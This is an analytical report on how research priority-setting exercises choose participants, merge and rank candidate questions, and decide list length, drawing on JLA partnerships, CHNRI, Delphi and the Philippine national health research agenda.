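# Setting research priorities across stakeholders and deciding how many to retain

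## What a priority-setting exercise is and what it should deliver

A priority-setting exercise is an organised process in which chosen participants reduce many possible research topics to a shorter agreed list. Funders, research institutes and governments use these lists to decide what researchers should study first. Most experience with these exercises comes from medicine. Grill (2021), in *Involving stakeholders in research priority setting*, found 731 projects up to the end of 2020 that involved people other than researchers, and 93% of those projects dealt only with health. Among the rest, environmental research was the most common subject. More recently, people working on AI safety have begun to draw up shared agendas.

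The usual argument for hola priority-setting exercise is that researchers choosing alone may neglect what matters to the people who live with the results. Tong, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)*, cite a comparison of 14 exercises with patients. Drug treatments made up 18% of the priorities from those exercises, while 58% of the clinical trials in the same fields tested drugs. The gap suggests that the patients would have spent the money differently, though it doesn't prove that they were right.

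In this report, a candidate question is a research question or area that has been proposed but not yet selected. A retained priority is a candidate question on the final published list, and the cut-off is the rule or rank that separates retained priorities from the rest. A stakeholder group is a set of participants who share a role or interest, such as patients, academics, company researchers or officials.

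Other activities also produce lists of research questions. A literature review finds where evidence is missing, but a gap may exist because nobody needs the answer. Tong and colleagues exclude evidence mapping and value-of-information analysis from the scope of their guideline because stakeholders take no direct part in them. Evidence mapping charts which questions existing studies cover. In value-of-information analysis, economists calculate how much a decision would improve if further research reduced the uncertainty behind it. A roadmap written by one team may draw on wide reading and good judgement, but it records that team's view, and outsiders have no formal way to change it.

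A priority-setting exercise differs from a funder's internal decision mostly in the organisers' power to act on the result. Viergever, Olifson and colleagues, in *A checklist for health research priority setting* (2010), point out that an organisation or country setting priorities for its own funding is likely to have a way of acting on them. Many exercises produce lists that somebody else has to carry out. Their organisers need to persuade others to act, so they should tell readers who chose the priorities and how, as well as what the priorities are.

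The list also has to be specific enough to act on. Yoshida (2016), in *Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research*, observed that the methods she reviewed typically point to broad areas where more research is needed. A funder can put money into an area such as "mental health services", but it is too broad for a study to answer.

### The stages of an exercise

A small committee called the steering group starts by setting the scope of the exercise. It decides which places and people the research should serve, what kinds of question count (causes, treatments, the running of services), who should act on the list of priorities and how many years the list should last. The group also decides who takes part and sets the rules. However, Grill found a steering group or advisory board with stakeholders on it in only 23% of projects, and almost all the others had no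 governing body.

Once the steering group has chosen the participants, the organisers collect candidate questions, often through an open survey. In 86% of Grill's projects, stakeholders could nominate their own questions. In the rest, researchers or a literature review supplied the starting list, and stakeholders could only judge what was on it. The organisers then merge duplicates, drop whatever falls outside the scope and reword the rest as questions that a study could address. A steering group could tilt the result at this stage without anyone noticing. *Research prioritisation in preparedness for and response to outbreaks of high-consequence pathogens*, a review of 125 publications, found that 38% did not describe how the organisers had grouped the priorities.

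The next step is to remove questions that research has already answered. The James Lind Alliance (JLA) is a British body whose partnerships bring patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on ten research priorities for a health condition or setting. It requires candidate questions to be checked against systematic reviews, which search for all the studies on a question by a stated method. A question stays on the list if no reliable, up-to-date systematic review answers it.

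Elsewhere the check seems to be rare. Lund, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of systematicity in research prioritisation processes*, found a literature review in only 16% of 416 exercises and called this inexcusable. Their figure is probably too low, because they relied on what 12 earlier reviews had recorded about each exercise and didn't check the original reports. They also cite a study of World Health Organization (WHO) exercises in which the share was 52%. Even at 52%, about half of the exercises risked asking for research that already existed.

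Then the participants shorten the list. In 49% of Grill's projects, the stakeholders decided on the final set by discussion, and in 51% the organisers calculated it from ratings, rankings or votes.

The next step is publication, and many published exercises don't explain how they set their priorities. Tong and colleagues cite a review of exercises on chronic disease in childhood in which only 50 of 84 reported how they had collected and ranked topics. In a similar review from Iran, 22 of 36 studies listed their priorities without giving any methods. Readers of such a list can't tell how many people chose it.

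The last stage is follow-up: somebody goes back later and checks what happened to the priorities. Organisers often leave it out. *What Matters Most*, the report of an Australian exercise on cancer in children and adolescents, sets out the standard JLA sequence in seven phases:

1. set up the partnership and its steering committee
2. survey people for unanswered questions
3. merge the responses into summary questions
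4. check the literature to confirm that the questions are unanswered
5. shortlist through a second survey
6. agree on the top ten at a workshop
7. disseminate the priorities

The sequence ends with dissemination. Lund and colleagues cite a finding that 78% of processes had no follow-up after the agenda was published. By contrast, *What do we know about evidence-informed priority setting processes* (Tan, Nagraj and colleagues, 2022) proposes a four-phase framework for national agendas in which two phases, follow-up and sustainability, come after the priorities are set.

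### Four steps of completion

Anyone who follows up on retained priorities must decide what to count as completion, which has four steps: funded, under way, answered and used in practice. Studies that follow up published priorities measure different steps, so their completion rates may not be comparable.

Suppose a partnership publishes ten priorities about sleep on hospital wards. Five years later, seven have a grant. Studies have started on five of those seven, while the other two are still waiting for ethical approval. Two of the five studies have finished and settled their question, and hospitals have changed what they do because of one of those two.

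| Step counted | What the checker looks for | Priorities that have reached it | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | A grant or budget for work on the question | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Under way | A study that has started | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Answered | Results that settle the question | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Used in practice | A guideline, service or policy that changed because of the answer | 1 of 10 | 10% |

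The same list can accurately be described as 70% complete or 10% complete. Smaller choices also change the rate. A checker who counts only studies still running would report 30% under way, because two of the five have finished. A broad priority, such as how to make wards quieter at night, might get one small trial of earplugs, which some checkers would count as an answer and others would not. The steps don't always happen in order. For example, a doctoral student may start work on a question that never wins a grant. The later steps take time, so a check after two years will find few answers, however good the list was.

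The standard guidance doesn't specify which step to use. Viergever and colleagues suggest reviewing the research performed or the funding allocated, which covers only the early steps.

### Where the methods came from

Formal methods have several separate origins. The oldest in common use is the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before they rate again. It dates mainly from the 1950s, when its purpose was forecasting. The earliest exercise in Grill's collection is a 1975 Delphi survey of priorities in clinical nursing research.

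Another line of methods came from national planning in poorer countries. Yoshida traces it to 1990, when the Commission on Health Research for Development introduced Essential National Health Research, a step-by-step guide that emphasises equity. The 2000s brought a management process from the Council on Health Research for Development and the Combined Approach Matrix, a grid for organising evidence on disease burden, costs and current spending. Much of this work arose from concern that less than 10% of the world's health research money went to conditions affecting 90% of its population. According to Yoshida, these tools help organisers assemble evidence but do not rank the priorities.

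The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method was designed to rank research questions by having experts score each one against fixed criteria. In *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, Rudan (2025) recounts that he led its development with World Bank funding and first presented it in Cairo in 2006. The James Lind Alliance (JLA) started in Britain in 2004 according to Tong and colleagues, or 2003 according to Grill. It aimed instead to give patients and carers a say alongside clinicians. Conservation scientists developed the "100 questions" exercise, in which researchers and practitioners cut a long list of submitted questions to about a hundred.

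### Which methods organisers use

Yoshida counted the methods used in 165 health research priority-setting exercises published between 2001 and 2014. CHNRI was the most common, at 26%, followed by Delphi at 24%. Another 19% used a mix of expert panels and group discussions that the organisers barely described. Literature reviews combined with questionnaires accounted for 9%, the JLA method for 8%, and online surveys without a meeting for 8%. About 3% reported no clear process. Yoshida forecast that CHNRI, the JLA method and the Combined Approach Matrix would gradually replace Delphi and the loosely described consultations, because structured tools had been spreading since 2007.

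Later counts do not bear this out for Delphi.

| Review | Exercises counted | Delphi | CHNRI | JLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida | 165, from 2001 to 2014 | 24% | 26% | 8% |
| Grill | 731, from 1975 to 2020 | 30% | 5% | 17% |
| Lund and colleagues | 416, taken from 12 earlier reviews | no separate figure | 3% | 5% |

Most of the steep fall in CHNRI's share probably comes from differences between Yoshida's and Grill's counting rules. Yoshida's 26% amounts to about 43 exercises by 2014, but Grill found only 38 up to 2020, even though the cumulative number published cannot fall. Grill left out projects in which only researchers took part, which was bound to lower the count for CHNRI, a method built around expert scorers. Grill also collected reports directly from the JLA's website, which must have raised the JLA's share.

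Neither rule explains why Delphi ranks first, though, and narrower reviews are consistent with Grill's finding. *Research priority setting in obesity* also found Delphi the most common way of deciding, and in the review of outbreak research, eight publications used Delphi and five used CHNRI.

CHNRI has spread, and *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine* reports more than 200 uses. Rudan, who developed the method, writes that it became the most widely used approach within a decade. That claim fits Yoshida's figures but not Grill's. Yoshida was also involved with the method, and co-wrote *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, part of a series of guidance papers, in the same year as her forecast. Use of structured methods has grown, but alongside that of Delphi.

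Many research priorities are set without a named method. *Ethics and health research priority setting* cites a study of 2,145 research priorities that programmes at WHO headquarters issued between 2002 and 2017. Delphi produced 107 of them and CHNRI 30, while most came from consulting experts, often with a literature review. These percentages deserve some caution because Tan and colleagues rated 31 reviews of priority setting, including Yoshida's, and judged them all to be of low or critically low quality.

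### What the guidance covers, and the length of the list

Organisers usually refer to two documents. One is a checklist by Viergever and colleagues, who identified nine themes of good practice from the literature, interviews and 230 documents on WHO exercises. Five themes concern preparation, which are understanding the context, considering an existing step-by-step method, including the right people, gathering information, and planning early for who will carry out the priorities. Two concern the decision, covering the criteria and the method for applying them. The last two are evaluation and transparency. The checklist prescribes very little because they think the best approach depends on the setting and that a single gold standard is neither attainable nor appropriate.

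Lund and colleagues disagree in part. They hold that every exercise, whatever its setting, needs experts, stakeholders, a literature review and a transparent ranking, and they found all four in just one of their 416 studies. That count is questionable because they classed the JLA method only under Delphi approaches and literature reviews, although it has patients and clinicians, a literature check and a ranking. Their case for checking the literature is still strong, since it makes no sense in any setting to request research that someone has already done.

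REPRISE, the guideline from Tong and colleagues, deals with reporting and makes no judgement on quality. It has 31 items in ten domains:

- context and scope
- governance and team
- the framework used, if any
- stakeholders
- collection of priorities
- prioritisation
- output
- evaluation and feedback
- implementation
- funding and conflicts of interest

Under these items, authors report how they recruited participants, how many took part from each group, how they merged and reworded submissions, how they checked whether research had already answered a question, and how they plan to evaluate the list's impact.

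Both documents give little guidance on how long the list should be. None of the nine themes covers it. Authors following REPRISE report the number of topics at each stage and the threshold for excluding topics, but no item calls for them to explain why the cut-off fell there. Tong and colleagues note only that final lists generally contain 10 to 20 questions or topics. An exercise could satisfy all 31 items with a list of ten or a hundred, even if nobody had asked how many studies the likely funders could pay for.

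## Deciding whom to consult: stakeholder groups and regions

The choice of participants can affect both which priorities make the list and whether anyone funds the research afterwards. Evidence for one effect isn't evidence for the other. Suppose a charity adds carers to a panel of doctors, and half of the top ten changes. If no funder reads the list, this won't change any research. An organiser who invites the officials in charge of a research budget might get the same list as before but see more of it funded.

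### Who usually takes part

In Grill's collection, organisers most often consulted doctors and patients (43% of projects each), followed by researchers (41%), nurses and allied health professionals (37% each) and family or carers (27%). The average project involved 2.9 groups, but 29% consulted only one. The true share of projects that consulted researchers must be higher, because Grill left out exercises that involved only researchers.

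Patients, carers and other members of the public had no part in 52% of the projects. In another 30%, they answered surveys or joined interviews and focus groups but did not help run the exercise. Only about 18% gave them an active role, such as a seat on the steering group. That share grew to about a third of the projects published each year from 2018 to 2020.

Nearly two thirds of Grill's projects took place in Europe and North America, compared with 5% in Africa and 1% in South America. Exercises about poorer countries involve a different mix of people. *How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries* (McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor, 2014) reviewed 91 of them. Every exercise involved researchers and about three quarters involved governments, but only 29% formally considered the views of patients or the community. International organisations or collaborations started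 46% of the exercises. A more recent review, *Research Priority Setting Exercises in Neglected Tropical Diseases*, found a similar pattern in 15 exercises.

| Group consulted | Grill, 731 projects | McGregor and colleagues, 91 exercises | *Research Priority Setting Exercises in Neglected Tropical Diseases*, 15 exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 41% | 100% | 14 of 15 |
| Patients (or community) | 43% | 29% | 6 of 15 |
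| Government or policymakers | 15% policymakers, 7% agencies | about 75% | 15 of 15 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 9% | 51% | 11 of 15 |
| Funders | 6% | 16% | 4 of 15 |
| Industry or private sector | 2% | 10% | 1 of 15 |

Few participants in any of the three reviews were funders, although funders decide which priorities get money. Some government participants probably also controlled research budgets, so the figures may undercount funders. Even so, most organisers seem to have drawn up their lists of priorities before looking for funding.

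### Whether patients and researchers want different research

The best-known evidence that these groups differ is a 2000 study of osteoarthritis of the knee by Tallon and colleagues, summarised in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015). Tallon's team compared the published studies of treatments with what patients, rheumatologists, physiotherapists and general practitioners wanted. The vast majority of the studies tested drugs, but none of the four groups had much enthusiasm for more drug trials. Patients and clinicians wanted rigorous evaluations of physiotherapy and surgery, and better evidence on education and coping strategies. The disagreement was therefore between the people who use research, both patients and clinicians, and the people who fund it or carry it out.

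Crowe and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They took all 149 priorities from the first 14 JLA partnerships, which finished between 2007 and 2013 and dealt with conditions such as asthma, stroke, eczema and tinnitus. Two of the researchers classified every treatment mentioned in the priorities. They then classified the treatments in random samples of trials registered between 2003 and 2012 that recruited in the UK.

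| Where the treatments came from | Treatments mentioned | Of which drugs | Drug share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 JLA partnerships | 126 | 23 | 18% |
| 879 non-commercial trials | 1,069 | 397 | 37% |
| 803 commercial trials | 798 | 689 | 86% |

The 58% that Tong and colleagues cite comes from pooling commercial and non-commercial trials. Pooling exaggerates the gap, because companies that sell drugs test drugs. Non-commercial trials are the fairer comparison. Their drug share is 37%, about double the share in the JLA priorities.

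Even that gap may partly reflect things other than people's preferences. Crowe and colleagues selected trials by date and country, not by disease, so they compared 14 conditions with the whole of medicine. Drugs may matter less for cleft lip or urinary incontinence than for cancer. The JLA's literature check probably also removes more drug questions than other questions, since researchers have run so many drug trials. The classification also put priorities that named no specific treatment, such as how to reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, into an "other" category among the non-drug treatments, although the answer could be a drug.

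Trials are also an imperfect record of what researchers want to study. Crowe and colleagues point out that drug trials are usually easier to design, run and interpret than trials of psychological therapies or of ways to organise services, so a researcher could share the patients' priorities and still apply for money to test a drug.

Crowe and colleagues describe a 2003 study in which Chalmers and colleagues compared randomised trials that the main non-commercial funders in the UK had supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the medical charities mostly waited for researchers to propose topics, and the resulting trials mainly tested drugs and mainly concerned cancer and heart disease. The health departments and the National Health Service research programmes mostly chose topics themselves and then invited proposals. Their trials covered many more kinds of treatment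 and a much wider range of health problems. This suggests that who chooses the topics affects which ones are chosen, even where no company stands to profit. But a health department also has a service to run, and might have favoured a wider range of topics under any procedure.

These studies establish that patients and clinicians ask for different research from what gets done, but not how far a panel of researchers would change its list if patients joined it. To find out, organisers would have to give patients and researchers the same candidate questions and publish each group's choices separately.

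### Measuring how far two lists agree

Suppose that patients and researchers each choose a top ten from the same 40 candidate questions, and that six questions are on both lists. Each group then has four choices of its own, so the two lists contain 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 distinct questions. The overlap is the number of shared questions divided by the number of distinct ones:

6 / 14 = 0.43

Statisticians call this measure the Jaccard index. It is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

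Whether 0.43 is high depends on how much overlap chance would produce. If the researchers had picked ten of the 40 questions at random, each question on the patients' list would have had a 10 in 40 chance of being picked, so the expected number of shared questions is 10 × 10/40 = 2.5. Two random lists would share six or more questions less than 1% of the time. The two groups in the example share six, far more than chance would explain, even though four of the ten questions on each list are missing from the other.

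A report that two groups "agreed on six of their top ten" is hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of candidate questions. If the steering group had cut the pool to 15 before the groups voted, they would share 10 × 10/15 = 6.7 questions on average by chance, so six would be slightly worse than random. According to Crowe and colleagues, JLA workshops start from a shortlist of up to 30. With 30 questions, the average overlap by chance is 3.3.

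A low overlap between two groups' top-ten lists doesn't prove that the groups differ, because one group might not reproduce its own list if it voted again. Organisers can check this by splitting the patients at random into two halves and comparing the top ten of each half. If the halves share only six questions, an overlap of six with the researchers is not evidence that patients and researchers have different priorities. Comparing the full rankings also helps, because a question that patients place tenth and researchers eleventh counts as a complete disagreement when only the top tens are compared.

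All of this assumes a common pool of candidate questions. If each group has written its own, somebody has to decide whether "breathing exercises for asthma" and "controlling asthma without drugs" are the same question, and the overlap between groups will depend on that judgement.

### Regional consultation in the Philippines

The Philippines has published four editions of its National Unified Health Research Agenda (NUHRA) since 2006, and the role of its regions has changed from one edition to the next. The agenda guides public spending on health research. Four core agencies support it: the Department of Health, the Commission on Higher Education, the National Institutes of Health at the University of the Philippines Manila, and the Philippine Council for Health Research and Development (PCHRD), which is the main funder.

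PCHRD's *National Unified Health Research Agenda 2017-2022* (2023) describes the 2006 edition as bottom-up, with regional meetings producing priorities that then went to a national consultation. For the 2011 edition, the core agencies pooled their own priorities and sent the result to the regions. The two later editions returned to regional meetings, combined with national input. *Implementing Lessons Learned from Past Versions of the Philippine National Unified Health*, by Otayza, de Veyra and Lopez, examines what happened to the priorities in the two early editions.

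| Edition | Regional input | What the edition retained | Priorities later funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | Regional consultations, then a national one | 422 priorities | 96 (23%) |
| 2011–2016 | None at the start; core agencies set the priorities | 56 priorities | 45 (80%) |
| 2017–2022 | 17 regional consultations, merged with agency priorities | 6 themes | No figure reported |
| 2023–2028 | 17 regional workshops sending ten priorities each | 170 priorities, merged into 11 themes | Still running |

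(In one passage Otayza and colleagues give the share for the first edition as 14%, which is a slip, since 96 of 422 is 23%.)

In the table, the edition that did not consult the regions has more than three times the implementation rate of the one that did, but this is weaker evidence against regional consultation than it first appears. Otayza and colleagues counted a priority as implemented when an institution had received funds for it, and did not check whether the projects finished. There are no figures for any edition on how many research questions were answered. The long list from the 2006 consultation also had more than twice as many funded priorities as the shorter list, 96 against 45. The topics in the two editions may have differed in breadth, so this comparison is imperfect too, but the 2006 list cannot be dismissed as unused.

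Priorities in the second edition also had a much better chance of finding a funder. In the first, each of the 422 priorities was the responsibility of a single agency or group of agencies. In the second, the four core agencies' areas overlapped so much that the 56 priorities had 156 agency assignments in total. On average, almost three agencies could fund each priority, and it counted as implemented if any of them did.

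Implementation of the first edition's priorities also varied widely between agencies, although all of them worked from the same consultation. The Department of Health, with its internal units and partners, implemented 12 of its 187 priorities (6%), while all the other bodies together implemented 84 of 235 (36%). The Food and Nutrition Research Institute implemented all six of its priorities, and PCHRD 14 of 31. For the second edition, the Department of Health set up a programme to manage its own research. It then funded work on 19 of its 35 priorities, but only 39 of the 104 studies it supported matched the agenda.

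Most of the early shortfall was therefore in one department, which did much better once it had chosen the priorities itself and had a programme to fund them. Otayza and colleagues, citing an earlier official assessment, also blame the lack of formal agreements with the responsible agencies, weak publicity, the absence of monitoring and unclear funding. Many researchers had never heard of the agenda. The research workforce also grew, from 78 researchers per million people in 2011 to 189 in 2017, according to *Achieving a Responsive Philippine Health Research Agenda* by Lopez, Dizon and Regis. Any of these changes could have raised the share of funded priorities without a change in who was consulted.

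Accounts differ on how widely the 2006 organisers consulted. PCHRD praises them for including non-governmental organisations and both public and private universities. Otayza and colleagues call the approach a mix of bottom-up and top-down, but Lopez and colleagues report minimal engagement with the private sector, academics and industry.

The agency-led edition had weaknesses that are not reflected in the 80% figure. Health technology development, one of its four areas, received 95.5% of the money. Most of the institutions that PCHRD and the Department of Health funded were in the capital region. Officials told Lopez and colleagues that the edition was "too oriented to the core agencies" and missed local needs.

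Figures on completed studies exist for only one funder, PCHRD. Lopez and colleagues counted 69 for 2006 to 2011 and 160 for 2012 to 2017. They assumed that every study PCHRD funded matched the agenda, and several studies could address the same priority, so these counts can't be turned into a completion rate. There is even less evidence that anyone used the results. Otayza and colleagues state that 55 studies under the first edition contributed to policies and 39 to programmes, while Lopez and colleagues cite PCHRD as reporting only one of each. The larger figures may cover all the agencies. Neither paper has data on use for the second edition.

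For the 2017 edition, organisers held a two-day consultation in each of the 17 regions. De Veyra, Dorotan and colleagues counted 312 participating organisations in *Stakeholders in the Development of the National Unified Health Research Agenda*. Although these were regional meetings, the largest group, 110, came from national government agencies, while 27 came from local governments. Each region had 13 to 29 organisations, and three regions had no non-governmental organisation present. Some invited organisations never replied, and others couldn't attend on the date.

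The organisers then combined the regional lists with national priorities from the Department of Health and PCHRD, and grouped them all into six themes. One theme, "responsive health systems", is so broad that a completion rate for it would mean little. *Evaluation of the Philippine National Unified Health Research Agenda 2017-2022* (2023) drew on 40 interviews and research output data from the regions. Its published summary recommends more resources, better monitoring and closer links between researchers and policymakers, but does not give the share of priorities that were funded or finished.

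Some funders work from the agenda. In *Advancing health through evidence assisted decisions with health policy and systems research*, a study of a Philippine grant programme, a staff member says that "all of the grants we give out are aligned with the NUHRA". This is weak evidence of uptake, because almost any health study would fit under one of the agenda's six themes.

### Whether regions rank the same candidates differently

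The 2023 edition comes closest to a comparison between regions. The Philippine National Health Research System's *NUHRA 2023-2028* (2024) reports workshops with 467 participants across all 17 regions. Each region scored its candidate questions and sent its top ten to the national level. However, each region wrote its own candidates and chose its own scoring criteria. Innovation made up 27% of the score in Region 3, while participants in Region 2 left it out. Regions 4B and 5 each picked five criteria from the same menu of 15 and had only two in common, close to the average of 1.7 expected if they had picked at random. A topic could therefore score well in one region and badly in another because the criteria differed, even if both regions needed it equally.

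*Priority setting for new systematic reviews* (Effa, 2019) describes three exercises with the same difficulty. Between 2016 and 2018, organisers in Africa sought to identify the topics that most needed a systematic review. They used a modified Delphi method in West Africa, a mixture of approaches in Central Africa, and a series of stakeholder discussions at several levels in Southern and Eastern Africa. Effa concludes that subregional cooperation can identify priorities specific to a region. That may well be right, but because each region used a different method, any differences between the three lists could come from the method or the region.

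Regional panels would plausibly rank a common list differently, but the Philippine and African exercises don't demonstrate it. To test this properly, organisers would have people in several regions score the same candidates against the same criteria, then publish the scores for each region. Such comparisons are hard to find, whether by region or by national income. They would take little extra work, because organisers already know who gave which score and only need to add a column for each region. The results would be unreliable if a region had only four or five scorers.

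### What wider consultation changes

The evidence is better for some effects of wider consultation than for others.

Some consultations appear to have produced new candidates that specialists had missed. After the JLA partnership on asthma, Stephen Holgate, who chaired the UK Respiratory Research Collaborative, said that breathing exercises would never have emerged as a topic with so much support if patients and researchers had not met. According to Crowe and colleagues, a randomised trial of breathing exercises was funded as a result. The Philippine agenda of 2023 may be another example. One of its 11 themes is halal in health, which includes medicines made according to Islamic rules. No such theme appears in the Philippine National Health Research System's overview of the three earlier editions. It could have come from the regional workshops, though national stakeholders could also propose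 topics.

The evidence that changing who is consulted alters the ranks is much weaker. The JLA comparison is indirect for the reasons already given, and the regional exercises changed the candidates, the criteria or the method as well as the participants.

Evidence on local legitimacy comes mostly from the participants. De Veyra and colleagues found in feedback from the 2017 regional meetings that participants valued the discussion and the range of organisations, and wanted still more groups to attend. Nobody asked the researchers and officials who had stayed away what they thought of the list, though their views would be more telling.

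The asthma trial is only one example of successful later uptake, and too many other factors could explain the Philippine record. A comparison across many exercises isn't possible yet either, because so few organisers have published any follow-up.

The choice of whom to consult most clearly affects the length of the list. If 17 regions each send ten priorities, the national organisers receive 170 entries. These could cover as few as ten distinct topics, if every region sent the same list, or as many as 170, if no two regions shared a topic. FlipScience's *National Unified Health Research Agenda, DOST-PCHRD* describes a related Philippine agenda on disasters and climate change, for which the 17 regions produced 121 topics. Organisers can cap each region's contribution, as they did in 2023, or merge similar topics afterwards, as they did in both exercises. Merging reduced the 170 priorities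 to 11 themes and the 121 topics to seven.

### The case for and against broad consultation

One argument for consulting widely is fairness. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a larger and more varied group would better reflect the community's values. The Philippine organisers accepted exactly ten priorities from each region to keep the process fair between regions.

Treating regions equally can give participants unequal influence, though. Region 3 had 19 participants and Region 2 had 48, and both sent ten priorities. Organisers could weight the votes instead, but would then have to defend the weights. Holding many meetings doesn't guarantee a variety of participants either. In 2023, 86% of the participants came from institutions that already belonged to the regional research consortia.

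Supporters also point to local knowledge. McGregor and colleagues found that many poorer countries lack their own disease data, so planners rely on regional or global estimates that ignore local conditions. They also note that priorities set globally are hard to apply across such different settings. People who work in a region can fill some of these gaps. *Operationalizing the Development of the National Unified Health Research Agenda 2017-2022* reports that the analysis of each region's situation became more accurate when staff based there helped write it.

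But this supports hiring local staff at least as much as holding large meetings. Participants in the same exercise complained that some of the regional data they received were out of date, and a large meeting can't easily make up for a missing disease survey. Participants may also favour topics they already know. The Philippine National Health Research System warns that bottom-up processes can encourage short-sightedness and protect the status quo, so it combined the regional workshops with national input.

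People who helped to write a list should also feel some ownership of it and be more willing to act on it. The Department of Health's experience fits this well, since it funded far more of the priorities it had chosen itself. The argument has limits, though, because hundreds of people in the regions had helped to make the 2006 list and most of them had no research budget. Ownership helps most when the people who feel it can pay for studies or carry them out. An organiser with room for one more group might therefore do better to invite a funder than to hold another regional meeting, unless the main purpose is to give people a voice.

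The most obvious objection to wide consultation is its cost. The Philippine organisers could afford only 30 to 40 places per region in 2023, and *Operationalizing the Development of the National Unified Health Research Agenda 2017-2022* lists staff workload among its lessons. Online scoring, which the 2023 participants did through forms on their phones, saves some effort. It doesn't entirely replace meetings, since Effa found face-to-face contact crucial in all three parts of Africa. The cost of consultation has to be weighed against the gain from spending the research budget better. The core agencies allocated about 1.46 billion pesos to research under the 2011 edition, so if better priorities had made that money just 1% more useful, the gain would have been worth nearly 15 million pesos.

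A more serious objection is that many of those invited have no real influence. For *Stakeholder involvement in health research priority setting in low income countries*, Kapiriri (2018) interviewed 28 policymakers and practitioners who had helped to set national research priorities in Zambia. They thought funders had undue influence and that patients and the public were not effectively involved. Kapiriri suggests lack of education and resources as possible reasons. A long list of participants is then misleading, because it makes a decision made by a few people appear to have public backing.

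Organisers can address this. Effa reports that workshops on the purpose of systematic reviews helped people contribute meaningfully. Seats on the steering group give participants a say in the rules as well as the votes. The organisers of the Philippine workshops had each person present ideas in turn, partly because of power differences during the previous edition. If organisers cannot afford any of these measures, consulting fewer groups and saying so in the report would be more honest.

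The last objection is that wide consultation makes the questions vaguer. A national committee that receives 170 priorities has to shorten the list, and it is easier to group five regions' topics under one broad heading than to choose one and reject the other four. One entry in the 2023 agenda is "the impact of dietary habits on health outcomes", which could cover most of nutrition science.

However, the vagueness comes from merging priorities, and organisers can consult widely without merging everything. Philippine regions may keep as many priorities as they like in their own agendas. The national list could then include only the specific questions that several regions had nominated, worded so that a researcher could work from them, and the rest could stay in the regional agendas.

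## Choosing by discussion and voting

Many exercises shorten a long list of candidate questions by asking participants to judge each question as a whole, through discussion, voting or both, without scoring it against separate criteria. The JLA procedure, the Delphi method and the "100 questions" exercises all work this way, but they differ in how much participants talk to each other before they vote.

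### A JLA partnership from start to finish

The James Lind Alliance (2021) sets out its procedure in a guidebook. Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care*, describe a partnership that followed this procedure between May 2023 and February 2025. The partnership updated a 2015 list of priorities for the care of adults in the UK with a serious, life-limiting illness.

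A senior JLA adviser chaired the steering group, which had six patient and carer representatives, nine clinicians and six observers from research funders. A second group of 20 people, most of them bereaved relatives, advised throughout. According to *Ethics and health research priority setting*, JLA partnerships exclude companies, and they exclude researchers unless they are also clinicians, patients or carers. Clinicians who do research may attend the final workshop if they still treat patients and declare their interests.

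The first survey asked one open question about what future research should address. The team discarded seven responses from people who were only researchers and seven blank ones. The remaining 1,032 responses contained 2,052 separate submissions. About half of the responses came from health and social care professionals.

The team then removed 418 submissions and sorted the other 1,634 into nine areas. An information specialist, who handles the data in a JLA partnership, turned clusters of similar submissions into summary questions. A subgroup of people with personal or professional experience spent 12 hours refining these questions. They finished with 79 candidate questions, each representing an average of about 21 submissions.

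The team then checked the 79 questions against existing evidence and found 292 related systematic reviews. None answered a whole question, and only one question had a partial answer, so all 79 went forward. This was likely from the start, because a question counted as answered only if a review covered every aspect of it. One question was how to meet all of a person's physical, mental, practical, social and spiritual needs, which no single review is likely to cover. The check can remove narrower questions. An earlier JLA partnership on dementia removed submissions that research had already answered and passed them to a charity's communications team, since people evidently hadn't heard the answers.

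In the interim survey, 626 people rated each question on a four-point scale from "very low priority" to "very high priority". The JLA advises against rating scales at this stage because the scores tend to be very close together. It prefers that people choose ten questions, with or without ranking them. Hudson and colleagues piloted both versions and used the rating scale because the testers liked it better.

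The team shortlisted the top 20 questions from people with lived experience and the top 20 from professionals. The combined shortlist had 24 questions, so 16 were on both lists, compared with about five expected by chance (20 × 20/79).

Eleven professionals, five carers and four bereaved friends or relatives met in London in November 2024 to rank the shortlist. None of the 20 was living with a life-limiting illness.

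| Stage | Palliative care partnership | Range in the JLA guidebook's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents to first survey | 1,032 | 106 to 3,285 |
| Submissions | 2,052 | 443 to more than 14,000 |
| Questions in interim survey | 79 | 38 to 114 |
| Respondents to interim survey | 626 | 75 to more than 1,500 |
| Questions at workshop | 24 | 21 to 30 |

The number of questions varies enormously between partnerships in the early stages but very little at the workshop, where time limits how many people can discuss. The JLA recommends 12 to 30 participants and no more than 30 questions. Online workshops, which it introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic, usually take only 15 to 18 questions. Some exercises that borrow the method are much smaller throughout. In *Mapping the future*, an exercise on rheumatoid arthritis, 15 patients and four rheumatologists in focus groups produced 212 in-scope submissions,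 which the organisers merged into 36 questions.

It is harder to find out how such choices affect the results. *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review which found that reports of JLA exercises contain little about disagreements or what influenced the decisions.

### The nominal group technique

JLA workshops use a version of the nominal group technique, a structured meeting in which people first rank alone, then discuss, then rank together. In its basic form it has five steps:

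1. Each person writes down ideas, or ranks the items on a list, in silence.
2. Each person in turn presents their choices while a facilitator records them.
3. The group discusses the items to clear up misunderstandings and compare reasons.
4. Everyone ranks or votes.
5. The facilitator adds up the ranks, and the item with the lowest total comes first.

The JLA adds a second round with new groups. Participants rank the shortlist at home before the workshop. On the day, they split into three groups of up to ten, each with a mix of patients, carers and clinicians. Each person explains which questions they consider most and least important, usually their top and bottom three. The group then lays the questions out on cards and agrees on an order for all of them. The facilitators combine the three rankings, and participants move into new groups to revise the combined order. The facilitators combine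 the rankings again, and everyone then meets to agree on the top ten, voting if discussion doesn't settle it.

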